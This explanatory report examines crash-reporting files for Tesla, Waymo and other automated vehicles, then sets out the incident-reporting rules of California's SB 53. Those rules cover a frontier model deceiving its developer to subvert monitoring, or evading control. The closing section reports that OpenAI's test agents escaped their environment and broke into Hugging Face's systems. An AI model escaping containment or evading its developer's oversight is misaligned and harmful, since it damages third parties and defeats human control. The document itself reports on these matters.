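An opinion piece in CBT News, written while the case was open, warned that other carmakers and other industries could follow Tesla's example if it won. This seems less likely after the ruling, at least for manufacturers that have published their narratives for years, because they would struggle to show that they customarily keep that information private.

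Disclosure is also unlikely to discourage reporting here, because reporting is compulsory. Companies could still write vaguer narratives if they expected competitors to read them, but readers would learn more from a vague narrative than from a blank.

FOIA also requires agencies to release any harmless parts of a record that they can separate from the rest. The court was satisfied that NHTSA had met this duty. Still, a competitor seems unlikely to benefit from learning that a car had stopped at a red light when a truck hit it.

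The ruling applied to the records the Washington Post had requested, and it did not end Tesla's redactions in new reports. More than five months later, Lambert found that Tesla was still withholding the operating-conditions field on nearly all of its Level 2 reports. That field could show how often people use the system in conditions Tesla did not design it for.

### Seventeen robotaxi crashes

In May 2026, about two months after the ruling, Tesla gave up its confidentiality claims for all 17 crashes it had reported for its robotaxis in Austin, Texas. It refiled the reports and made the narratives public. Tesla's reasons are unclear, since it had just won the right to keep its Level 2 narratives secret.

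The crashes happened between July 2025 and March 2026. Each involved a 2026 Model Y carrying a safety monitor, an employee who watches the car. Nobody was hurt in 15 of them, and the other two caused minor injuries, one of which led to hospital treatment.

The table below compares some of the coded fields, as Electrek lists them, with the corresponding narratives.

| Month | Coded fields | What the narrative adds |
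|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Fixed object, 8 mph, minor injury | A remote operator drove the car up a curb and into a metal fence |
| July 2025 | SUV, 2 mph, minor injury with hospital treatment | The car was creeping forward at a yield sign when an SUV hit it from behind |
| September 2025 | Cyclist, 0 mph, property damage | A pedicab clipped the mirror of the car, which was waiting at a red light |
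| December 2025 | Fixed object, 17 mph, property damage | Uneven pavement punctured a tire, which touched a curb as the car pulled over |
| January 2026 | Pole or tree, 1 mph, property damage | The car backed into an electrical pole after finding an alley blocked |
| January 2026 | Bus, 0 mph, property damage | A turning bus scraped the waiting car with its bicycle rack |
| January 2026 | Fixed object, 9 mph, property damage | A remote operator drove the car into a construction barricade |

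Even without the narratives, readers could see that the robotaxi was at 0 mph in six of the crashes, so somebody else had probably run into it. They could also see that there were few injuries and that the speeds were mostly low. The highest was 27 mph, when a dog ran into the road. Electrek therefore goes a bit too far when it writes that the redactions had made it impossible to distinguish minor collisions caused by other drivers from serious failures of the system.

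The coded fields were most misleading for collisions with fixed objects. Of the crashes into a fence, a curb and a barricade in the table, two happened while a person was driving and one after a tire failed, according to the narratives. The coded fields make all three look as if Tesla's software drove into something.

Sorted by what the narratives describe, the 17 crashes look like this:

| What happened | Crashes |
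|---|---|
| Another road user ran into the robotaxi | 8 |
| A dog ran into the road and touched the bumper | 1 |
| A remote operator drove into something | 2 |
| The robotaxi touched a curb after a tire puncture | 1 |
| The software drove into something stationary | 5 |

The last row covers crashes into a metal chain at the entrance to a parking lot, a trailer hitch that stuck out into the street, an electrical pole, a curb and a parked tow truck. None of these crashes injured anyone, but a robotaxi should be able to avoid a parked truck.

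Electrek concludes that most of the crashes were not the fault of the autonomous system, which is right if the two crashes under remote operators don't count against it. But the safety monitor in both had asked for help because the software needed it. Across Tesla's whole robotaxi service, including the people who step in, the software or staff drove into something in 7 of 17 crashes.

Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, which relies on a TechCrunch report, confirms the two remote-operator crashes and adds that the operator in the July case sped up before hitting the fence. Other companies' remote workers typically advise the driving software rather than drive the cars. Both Tesla crashes were still reported as ADS crashes, presumably because the system had been on during the 30 seconds before impact.

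Tesla writes all these descriptions and can choose its wording. In the narrative that Engadget quotes, the car "made contact with a metal fence", which is a mild description of a person driving it over a curb and into the fence.

### Whom the secrecy helped and harmed

Electrek calls Tesla's redactions "a self-inflicted wound". This seems right for the eight crashes in which other road users ran into a robotaxi. Critics could cite the total of 17 crashes, and readers could not see how many were someone else's fault.

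But the secrecy helped Tesla with the remote-operator crashes. The fence crash happened in July 2025, the month after the robotaxi service opened. For about ten months afterwards, readers of the public file could not learn that a remote operator had been driving. During that time, people in Austin were deciding whether to ride in these cars, and Tesla was working towards removing the safety monitors. The secrecy also put other companies at a disadvantage, because anyone could study their mistakes in detail but not Tesla's.

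The release provides limited evidence about Tesla's claim that disclosure would damage its reputation. Electrek, which had repeatedly criticized the company's secrecy, reported that many of the crashes were not Tesla's fault. Engadget led with the remote operators and the service's slow progress. The coverage was mixed for Tesla, and neither article can show whether the release affected its sales or competitive position.

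Tesla has not released its Level 2 narratives. They may be riskier to publish than the robotaxi narratives, since they describe crashes in customers' cars, some of them fatal, and could help people who sue the company. The 17 robotaxi reports equal about 0.4 percent of the number of Level 2 crashes Tesla has reported. But if somebody sues for future robotaxi narratives, Tesla may find it harder to argue that it customarily keeps them private.

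### Matching blank reports to fatal crashes

Lambert is learning more about some of the Level 2 crashes by comparing Tesla's redacted reports with news stories about fatal crashes, many of which the press had covered as ordinary accidents. Lambert converts the time of day in the public file from UTC, the international standard, to local time and compares it with the time the police gave. The city, the vehicle and the death must also match.

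Two of these matches are described by Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, an article on the technology site The Next Web:

- At about 9:25 p.m. on October 6, 2025, a 2020 Model 3 had stopped in the center eastbound lane of Interstate 4 in Seminole County, Florida. One truck knocked it into another, killing the 43-year-old driver.
- Just after 3 a.m. on October 31, 2025, a 2020 Model 3 had stopped on the eastbound Loop 202 freeway in Mesa, Arizona. A Ford F-350 pickup struck it from behind, and the Tesla's driver died.

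Tesla reported for both crashes that the car was at 0 mph and that the company had verified the use of a driver assistance system. It withheld the narrative, the software version and the operating-conditions field.

Removing the day and part of the vehicle number did not prevent these matches. The news story gives the day, and the missing digits are hardly needed because few 2020 Model 3s were in a fatal crash in Mesa in October 2025, let alone shortly after 3 a.m.

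The time of day narrows the search a lot. Suppose that the file contained five other Tesla crashes in Mesa that month, and that crashes were equally likely at every minute of the day. The chance that one of the five fell within a given ten-minute window would be about

$$5 \times \frac{10}{24 \times 60} \approx 3.5\%$$

The chance of a false match would be much smaller still, because the other crash would also have to be fatal and involve the same model from the same year. The number five is made up, but it is probably too high for one city in one month.

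NHTSA's precautions work better against a reader who has only the file than against one who has also read a newspaper article about the crash. The second reader already knows the day, the road and perhaps the victim's name, and only has to find the right row. NHTSA could make this harder by giving the time in blocks of several hours, but the file would then be less useful for studying crashes at night or in rush-hour traffic.

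These matches can reveal that a particular driver was using driver assistance shortly before dying, even though the report is anonymized and Tesla's description of the crash is still withheld. Relatives may find this painful to see in public. They may also be learning of the system's role for the first time, which may give them a reason to ask Tesla for its data.

The matches also bear on the question about locations that the court left open. NHTSA had withheld addresses, zip codes and coordinates to protect privacy. The judge thought the privacy interest was at most slight because the spreadsheet does not identify anyone by itself, but it evidently can when combined with news stories. Since readers can already identify some fatal crashes without an address, publishing the locations would reduce privacy only a little more in those cases. It would make a bigger difference for minor crashes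 that no newspaper covered. Exact locations could also help researchers find the police reports, which might contain the information in Tesla's withheld narratives.

NHTSA sometimes discloses which problem it suspects in a crash, even if Tesla has withheld the narrative. When it expanded its investigation of FSD in poor visibility in March 2026, NHTSA (2026) listed six potentially related crashes by their report numbers, which anyone can look up in the public file.

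### What a match cannot establish

Even a definite match doesn't show why the two cars stopped. The software may have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, or stopped the car because the driver was no longer responding. The driver may have braked, or something in the car may have broken. The coded fields fit all of these explanations, which would call for very different remedies.

The "verified" entry also does not necessarily mean that the system was on at impact. Under the 30-second rule, the driver could have switched it off by then, either shortly before the car stopped or after it. Without the version field, readers may not be able to tell whether the driver was using FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system.

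Two similar deaths in one month are a good reason to investigate, but the matches can't show how common such crashes are. Lambert looks for deaths that reached the news, and the file doesn't include cars that stop on a freeway without being hit.

Electrek is also an open critic of Tesla. In his page on the matches, Lambert complains that the company always blames the driver, and Electrek says that Tesla fans call its writers "haters". Popa's article relies on Electrek for both matches, so it doesn't independently confirm them. The evidence for the 17 robotaxi crashes is stronger, because TechCrunch also reported on the narratives and anyone can read them in NHTSA's file. The fatal crashes are harder to check, but another newsroom could repeat the work with the same file and the local police reports.

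Popa describes similar secrecy in Europe. In April 2026, the Dutch vehicle regulator approved the supervised version of FSD under a United Nations regulation and sealed its safety review at Tesla's request. When Popa wrote in September, an EU-wide vote on the system was due in October. Europeans could not read the Dutch review or Tesla's account of the two American deaths to find out whether the system might stop on a freeway.

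## What investigators, researchers and reporters learned from the crash files

NHTSA's investigators can read the full crash reports, but researchers and reporters have only the public files. The investigators have used the reports to investigate a possible defect in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), and outsiders have learned a lot about the kinds of crashes automated vehicles have. Attempts to compare how often different vehicles crash have been less successful, except for Waymo, which publishes its mileage.

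### Tesla's FSD in glare, fog and dust

In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Tesla vehicles because of four General Order reports. In each case, a Tesla had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD on and then crashed. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another caused a reported injury, according to the document that opened the investigation, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024).

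NHTSA probably found this problem because of the General Order. It also collects complaints from the public, but its *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2024) lists none for this problem. An outsider would have struggled to spot the pattern in Tesla's redacted reports.

By March 2026, the count had risen to nine crashes, two of which NHTSA had learned about from Tesla itself. NHTSA then closed the first stage of the investigation with a summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), of what it had learned by questioning the company. In mid-2021, Tesla began replacing its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone. It also developed software meant to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software missed common conditions such as glare, or gave no warning until immediately before the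 crash. Tesla's answers also revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

According to the summary, the fatal crash happened on November 28, 2023, but Tesla did not submit its report until June 27, 2024, seven months later. Tesla may have learned of the crash late, so the delay isn't necessarily a violation. The day after it submitted the report, Tesla began developing an update to the warning software. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

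NHTSA also believes that Tesla may have under-reported crashes during parts of the period. Tesla told the agency that limitations in its internal data and labels had prevented it from identifying crashes with FSD consistently. So even a company with good telemetry may miss crashes, and readers of the public file can't tell which months are affected.

On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the last investigative step, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026). The investigation now covers 3,203,754 vehicles. The total rose by about 800,000 because it includes two more model years, not because NHTSA found the problem in that many more cars.

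On July 2, NHTSA sent Tesla a letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with 24 numbered requests. The table below compares some of the requests with what outsiders can see.

| Subject | Public crash file | What NHTSA asked Tesla for |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Month and time of day | Exact date and time |
| Place | City | Latitude and longitude |
| Software | Withheld | FSD version and firmware |
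| Course of the crash | Withheld | Video, vehicle logs and the timing of warnings |
| Exposure | Nothing | Monthly mileage for each driving mode and model since July 2024 |

NHTSA has also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document, "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. The agency also asked about a 2024 update that changed a warning from red to yellow and removed its chime.

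Tesla had until August 12 to answer. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of the requests, including those about "Radar Saves Us" and the crash logs. The request for mileage was not among the eight, so NHTSA should have received the mileage in August, though Tesla may have asked for confidentiality again. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a recall or closed the investigation since.

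### How many crashes the ADS file contains

Outsiders who want to study the crashes first have to clean the data. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, combined the archived and current ADS files, which had 3,773 rows. Keeping only the latest version of each report left 3,336. Jang then removed crashes in parking lots and those where nobody had verified that the system was on, which left 3,031 reports of 2,668 separate crashes. Counting each report as a separate crash would therefore overstate the total by about 14 percent.

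NHTSA's Same Incident ID worked well. Jang found only five pairs of reports that NHTSA had failed to link. Missing values can be a bigger problem for researchers. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026), which predicts how badly people get hurt in ADS crashes, used the archived file from July 2021 to June 2025. Removing records with invalid injury labels or missing variables reduced its sample to 1,477 crashes. If companies leave more blanks for some kinds of crashes than for others, such a sample won't be representative.

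Companies fill in some fields differently. When its cars drive themselves, Waymo enters "None" as the type of driver, whereas Cruise listed a remote operator. Searching for driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 by selecting "None" returns 455 Waymo crashes and one other.

An automated vehicle may be towed after a minor crash, because operators often fetch a car that can no longer drive itself, for instance when a light knock has put a sensor out of line. Trucks towed only the automated vehicle in 791 crashes, compared with 159 in which they towed the other party's, but the automated vehicles were not necessarily more damaged. If every tow counts as a sign of a serious crash, crashes while reversing seem to make up ten times as large a share of serious ADS crashes as of serious human ones. When Jang counted only tows of the other party's vehicle, no serious reversing crashes were left.

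Empty robotaxis also make the injury figures look better. Among the more serious crashes in the comparison, 28 percent of the robotaxi crashes injured somebody, compared with 66 percent of the human-driver crashes. About half of the robotaxis were empty. When they carried passengers, 44 percent of the crashes injured somebody, so the empty cars account for about 42 percent of the gap.

### Which kinds of crash occur

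Jang compared the mix of crash types in the ADS file with the mix in NHTSA's national sample of police-reported crashes. This comparison needs no mileage data because it starts from crashes that have already happened. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an AI model, classified each crash by type from its narrative.

Two differences appeared under every definition of a serious crash that Jang tried. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, such as a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, made up less than half as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones. For single-vehicle crashes, the driverless share was between 0.19 and 0.56 times the human share. The single-vehicle result is firmer because the coded fields can confirm that a car hit a pole, and they show that the model assigned too many crashes to this type. The fields don't record which way the vehicles were heading, so Jang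 could only estimate how many turning crashes the model might have missed.

Every rear-end crash between two cars has one that strikes and one that is struck. If a car's chance of being struck depends mostly on how much it drives, the number of times a group of cars is struck can stand in for its missing mileage. For human drivers as a whole, strikes divided by times struck is 1 by definition. For driverless vehicles, Jang got 0.121, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.23, so they rear-ended another car about once for every eight times another car rear-ended them.

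This shortcut fails if robotaxis get hit unusually often or rarely for the distance they drive. A study with actual mileage, described below, makes it possible to check. Per mile, Waymo's cars rear-ended others 91 percent less often than human drivers and got rear-ended 40 percent less often. Dividing the two rates gives

$$\frac{1 - 0.91}{1 - 0.40} = \frac{0.09}{0.60} = 0.15$$

which is close to Jang's ratio. But the rate of striking other cars was really 0.09 times the human one, so the shortcut makes the robotaxis look somewhat worse than they are.

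The companies' wording also affected the results. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other one, but the AI model identified this from the narrative in only 7. Although Jang had instructed the model to consider only who hit whom and to ignore blame, its answers still tended to follow the operator's account. Jang therefore used the coded fields for the rear-end ratio.

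### Joining Waymo's crashes to its mileage

The most useful independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied crashes from 2021 to 2024. Their main difficulty was that companies must tell NHTSA about scrapes that no human driver would report to the police, so the researchers read the narratives and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. Carrier Management (2026) reported that only 159 of 736 crashes (22 percent) qualified. Cruise, Zoox and other companies accounted for 70 of these, but the researchers could not calculate their crash rates because only Waymo's mileage was available.

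Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same four cities had 900,509 police-reported crashes in about 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower. If the 64 crashes were independent, the true reduction could be between roughly 60 and 76 percent, accounting only for chance.

The results by city vary more. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* gives reductions of 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and 35 percent in San Francisco, but an increase of 4 percent in Austin. The increase means very little because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, according to Collision Repair Mag, and the average human rate for the four cities implies about two crashes in that distance. Streetsblog USA (2026) noted that San Francisco's weaker result may reflect inconsistencies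 in which crashes count as police-reportable.

That judgment is the study's weak point, and the errors could go either way. Human drivers don't report every crash that they should, which makes the human rate too low and Waymo look worse. But the researchers may also have excluded Waymo crashes that the police did hear about. By the figures Jang cites, the police were involved in 16 percent of the crashes that IIHS judged not reportable, or about 92 crashes. Suppose that the police wrote a report on every one of them, and that Waymo's driverless count grew in proportion:

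$$64 \times \frac{159 + 92}{159} \approx 101 \text{ crashes, or about } 2.0 \text{ per million miles}$$

Waymo's rate would still be only half the human rate, so the result seems fairly robust for the places studied, which did not include freeways.

Waymo's own researchers had reached similar conclusions in two studies by Kusano and colleagues, which Jang summarizes. The first covered 7.1 million miles without a human driver and found 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes than expected from human benchmarks in earlier research. The later study covered 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash, and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo has an interest in such results, so the similar findings from IIHS add support, but they are only partly independent because IIHS also relied on Waymo's mileage and on narratives that Waymo wrote.

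Crash rates per mile can still be misleading. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insurance prices, divides all of Waymo's verified crash reports in four cities by an estimated 116 million miles. It estimates the mileage by interpolating between the milestones that Waymo announces, and gives a range of 4.8 to 6.3 reports per million miles, with a central estimate of about 5.4. For human drivers, *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a national average of 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. Comparing the two rates would make Waymo look far more dangerous than a human driver, but only the human rate is limited to police-reported crashes.

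| Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo compared with humans |
|---|---|---|
| 5.4 (all reports) | 2.1 (police-reported, whole country) | 2.6 times as many |
| 1.28 (police-reportable) | 2.1 (police-reported, whole country) | 39 percent fewer |
| 1.28 (police-reportable) | 4.06 (police-reported, same cities) | 68 percent fewer |

Only the last row compares similar crashes on similar roads. The national average includes freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile. It also counts a collision between two cars once, although both drivers had a crash. The rates of 5.4 and 1.28 cover different periods but are compatible, since 22 percent of 5.4 is about 1.2.

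### Fourteen robotaxi crashes and 800,000 miles

Reporters have used the files most convincingly to find individual crashes. By comparing versions of a report, they noticed that Tesla had changed a July 2025 robotaxi crash from "property damage only" to one that put someone in hospital. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counted 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026. Four were fatal, and the public had not connected any of the four with Autopilot or FSD. In October, Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, linked a redacted record to another death.

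Their best-known claim is a rate. In early 2026, several outlets reported that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin crash about four times as often as human drivers. Tesla had reported 14 crashes but no mileage up to the date of the calculation. Lambert started from a chart in Tesla's quarterly results, which showed about 700,000 paid miles through November 2025, and extrapolated to 800,000 by mid-January, as quoted in *Tesla's Not-A-Robotaxi Service* (2026), a post on DSHR's Blog. That makes one crash every 57,000 miles. Tesla says its average customer has a minor collision every 229,000 miles, so

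$$\frac{\text{robotaxi rate}}{\text{human rate}} = \frac{14 \times 229{,}000}{800{,}000} \approx 4.0$$

The estimate of 800,000 miles looks low. The service opened in late June, so 700,000 miles by the end of November is more than 130,000 a month, and another month and a half at that pace brings the total to about 900,000. If "paid miles" leaves out driving without a passenger, the cars drove even more. A study quoted on DSHR's Blog found that about 44 percent of Waymo's miles are empty. If the same share of Tesla's robotaxi miles were empty, its cars would have driven about 1.6 million miles in total.

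The choice of human benchmark matters even more. EVXL's *Tesla's Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* uses the three benchmarks in the first three rows below. The last row applies the method of the IIHS study. It counts only 3 of the 14 crashes, in line with the 22 percent that IIHS judged police-reportable, and compares them with the human rate in Waymo's four cities, one crash per 246,000 miles. Each number is the robotaxis' crash rate divided by the human rate.

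| Human benchmark | 800,000 miles | 900,000 miles | 1.6 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| One police-reported crash per 500,000 miles | 8.8 | 7.8 | 4.4 |
| One minor collision per 229,000 miles | 4.0 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| One crash per 200,000 miles, including unreported ones | 3.5 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| One police-reported crash per 246,000 miles, counting 3 of the 14 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The figure of nearly nine times is the least defensible. It compares every crash Tesla reported, even scrapes, with only the human drivers' crashes that were reported to police, as EVXL acknowledges. The 500,000-mile benchmark is also roughly the country's total miles driven divided by its number of crashes, so it has the same problem with two-car collisions as the national average above.

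The last row is the fairest comparison in principle, but it doesn't show that the robotaxis are as safe as human drivers. Tesla's share of police-reportable crashes could be higher than 22 percent. Its robotaxis hit an electrical pole and a metal fence, and under Jang's rules a crash is reportable if it damages the property of someone who isn't there. If 7 of the 14 crashes qualified, the rate would be about twice the human one at 800,000 miles. The ratio of 0.9 is also based on only three crashes, so allowing for chance, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.7.

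Commentators also disagree about whom to compare the robotaxis with. DSHR's Blog argues for taxi drivers, citing a New York study that found their crash rate was a third lower than that of other drivers. That comparison would raise Lambert's factor from four to six, but New York's taxi drivers may not be a good guide to Austin. For nearly all of these miles, a safety monitor sat in the car and could stop it, so the crash rate reflects both Tesla's software and the people watching it. The software alone would presumably have crashed more.

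### The senators' letter about Tesla's statistics

Tesla publishes crash rates of its own, and its executives have said that a car using FSD is ten times safer than one driven by a human. On June 16, 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine such claims. Their letter, which Senator Markey's office (2026) published, relies heavily on an investigation by Reuters and makes four objections:

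- Tesla counts its own crashes only if an air bag went off, but compares them with human crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, a broader category.
- It compares its cars with all vehicles on US roads, most of which are older and lack modern safety features.
- It attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on within five seconds before impact, whereas the General Order uses 30 seconds.
- It relies on data that the car transmits automatically, and a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends them.

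These are strong objections, and the first two are not new. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) had already listed vehicle age and definitions of severity among the reasons national crash rates are often a poor comparison. In the mistake with air bags, Tesla compared its severe crashes with a broader set of human drivers' crashes, which made it look safer. Reporters made the opposite mistake when they compared all of Tesla's robotaxi crashes, however minor, with a narrower set of human drivers' crashes, which made it look more dangerous.

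The senators could use the 30-second rule to question Tesla's five-second rule, but they could not calculate a better crash rate because the public files don't include miles driven. They therefore urged NHTSA to collect miles driven and the number of vehicles, as well as reports of traffic violations and blocked ambulances. They also asked for some information that is already on the form, such as the type of road. Their claim that Tesla redacts "all details" of its crashes was exaggerated, because most of the coded fields are public.

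On July 2, four days before the senators' deadline for answers, NHTSA demanded Tesla's monthly mileage in its letter about poor visibility. In the same letter, NHTSA quoted 15 public statements about FSD by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, including that FSD "can operate in all conditions", and asked whether each was accurate. The agency used a 15-second limit to define the crashes it asked about, so there are now three definitions of a crash with FSD, and the number of crashes depends on which one a reader uses.

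### Which questions the files can answer

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes between monitoring incidents and comparing systems. The crash files are good for monitoring. NHTSA needed only four reports to know where to look, although they could not show how often FSD fails in fog. Researchers can also use the files to establish that robotaxis seldom run into the car ahead, and reporters can use them to discover that a driver assistance system was on before a death.

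The crash files can't show which system is safer unless readers know how many miles each one drove. The comparison also has to use matching types of crashes, roads and time periods. Outsiders can attempt this comparison for Waymo, but they have only an estimate of the mileage for Tesla's robotaxis.

Even the comparison for Waymo may become harder to repeat. CollisionWeek's *IIHS Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash 68% Less Often Than Human Drivers* (2026) reported that Teoh and colleagues call their method of coding narratives unsustainable as the number of crashes grows, and that IIHS considers the federal monitoring system inadequate for a large expansion of automated vehicles. AI can read the narratives faster, but in Jang's study it assigned the right crash type in only about 74 percent of the cases that could be checked against the coded fields. Researchers would have to guess much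 less if NHTSA's form had a box for whether the police took a report and if they had each company's monthly mileage by city.

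## California's yearly report on critical AI safety incidents

SB 53, a California law on the most powerful AI models, took effect in January 2026. It requires the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to write a yearly report on critical AI safety incidents. The first report is due on January 1, 2027. It will probably name no companies and cover only a few incidents, or none, unlike NHTSA's crash files, which have thousands of rows, each with a company's name.

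### Who has to report

"Frontier developers" must report critical safety incidents. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines them as companies or people who have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Later rounds of training on the same model count towards the total. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

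Smaller frontier developers have to report incidents too, but they face no fine under SB 53 if they don't. A large developer that fails to report risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The news site CalMatters wrote that the law targets only companies above the $500 million mark, which is true of many of its duties but not of incident reporting.

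California doesn't seem to have published a list of the companies covered. McKay's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* gives OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind as examples. There are probably others, but not many, because few companies can afford to train models of this size.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

An event has to fit at least one of four categories:

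| Category | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| Stolen or altered weights | Someone accessed, changed or copied a frontier model's weights without authorization, and this led to death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophic harm | A catastrophic risk materialized and caused harm |
| Loss of control | Loss of control of a frontier model caused death or bodily injury |
| Deception | A frontier model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

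Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things in that incident:

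- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The law excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in similar form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

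This is a very high reporting threshold. If a thief copied the weights of the world's most capable model and sold them, the developer would not have to report the theft unless it led to an injury or catastrophic harm. Deception is the only category that does not require harm to have occurred, so developers will probably use it most. It is also the hardest to apply, because the developer has to judge whether its own model's behavior shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

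The report will cover less than people who followed the bill may expect. A press release on the California State Senate's website gave "major cyber-attacks" and "loss of model control" as examples of reportable incidents, but under the enacted law neither is reportable unless it involves an injury, catastrophic harm or deception of the developer.

### What a report contains, and when it is due

Cal OES has to provide a way to report incidents that asks for four items. The codified section, available on the legal website CounselStack, lists them:

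- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short and plain statement describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model, meaning use inside the company

Cal OES may ask for more than the four items, but it doesn't have to ask for the cause, the damage or how the developer responded. If it asks only for the four items, it could sort incidents only by date, category and internal use. To make a table of causes like ENISA's, officials would have to work out the causes from a short statement.

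Developers have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it, though an analysis by the California State Assembly describes the deadline as 15 days from the incident itself. The difference matters most for deception, which a developer might not notice for months.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. This can be the police or another authority instead of Cal OES. The 15-day rule is "subject to" the 24-hour rule, and it is unclear whether a developer that has alerted the police must also file with Cal OES. If it doesn't have to, the most urgent incidents could be missing from the yearly report.

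Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a secure portal where developers and members of the public can file incident reports confidentially. Large developers also use the portal to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, which are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. The page quotes the law but has no guidance on borderline cases and doesn't give the number of reports received.

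Incident reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so a newspaper can't use that law to get them the way the Washington Post tried to get Tesla's crash data under the federal equivalent. The Legislature exempted the reports because they may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason in the first weeks but a much weaker one once the response is over, and the exemption has no end date.

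Cal OES and the Attorney General may share the filings with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The law does not require them to do so, although CalMatters wrote that the contents will go to legislators and the Governor.

### What the yearly report has to cover

Section 22757.13(g) requires the yearly report to give "anonymized and aggregated information" about critical safety incidents that Cal OES has reviewed since the previous report.

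The law doesn't define "anonymized". Removing only people's names would change little, because a filing is mainly about a company and its model. CalMatters expects the report to hide which models were involved, which in practice means hiding the company too.

Cal OES must also leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, or public safety or national security, and anything that another law prohibits it from releasing. Protecting a company's reputation is not one of these grounds, so Cal OES can withhold an embarrassing but otherwise harmless fact only if it would identify the company.

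The requirement that the information be "aggregated" is a problem if there are very few incidents. ENISA could publish short descriptions of single outages without naming the operators, and these were more informative than many of its percentages. Cal OES may conclude that it can't do the same, because a description of one incident is not an aggregate. If there were only two incidents, its report might then contain little more than the count.

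Because the yearly report covers incidents that Cal OES has "reviewed", its figures won't cover a calendar year. Suppose a model deceives its developer on November 20, 2026, and the developer discovers this on December 18. The developer has until January 2, 2027, to file a report. If Cal OES reviews that filing later in January, the incident first appears in the yearly report due in January 2028, more than 13 months after it happened. Cal OES has no deadline for its reviews, so a backlog could delay incidents to a later yearly report.

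Cal OES must review reports from developers, but reviewing reports from the public is optional. The count could therefore be lower in a busy year because officials had no time to review the public's reports. It is also unclear whether the count will include reports that Cal OES reviewed and found did not meet the definition of a critical safety incident.

The law requires Cal OES to send the yearly report to the Legislature and the Governor, but not to post it online. Cal OES will probably post it anyway. The state's register of agency reports has an entry for it, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, with a space for a link, and Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* page lists many of its earlier reports. If Cal OES doesn't post it, anyone should be able to request it, because the Public Records Act exemption covers the filings and not the yearly report.

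### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the broadcaster KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its tests. OpenAI then publicly attributed the attack to its own models (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*).

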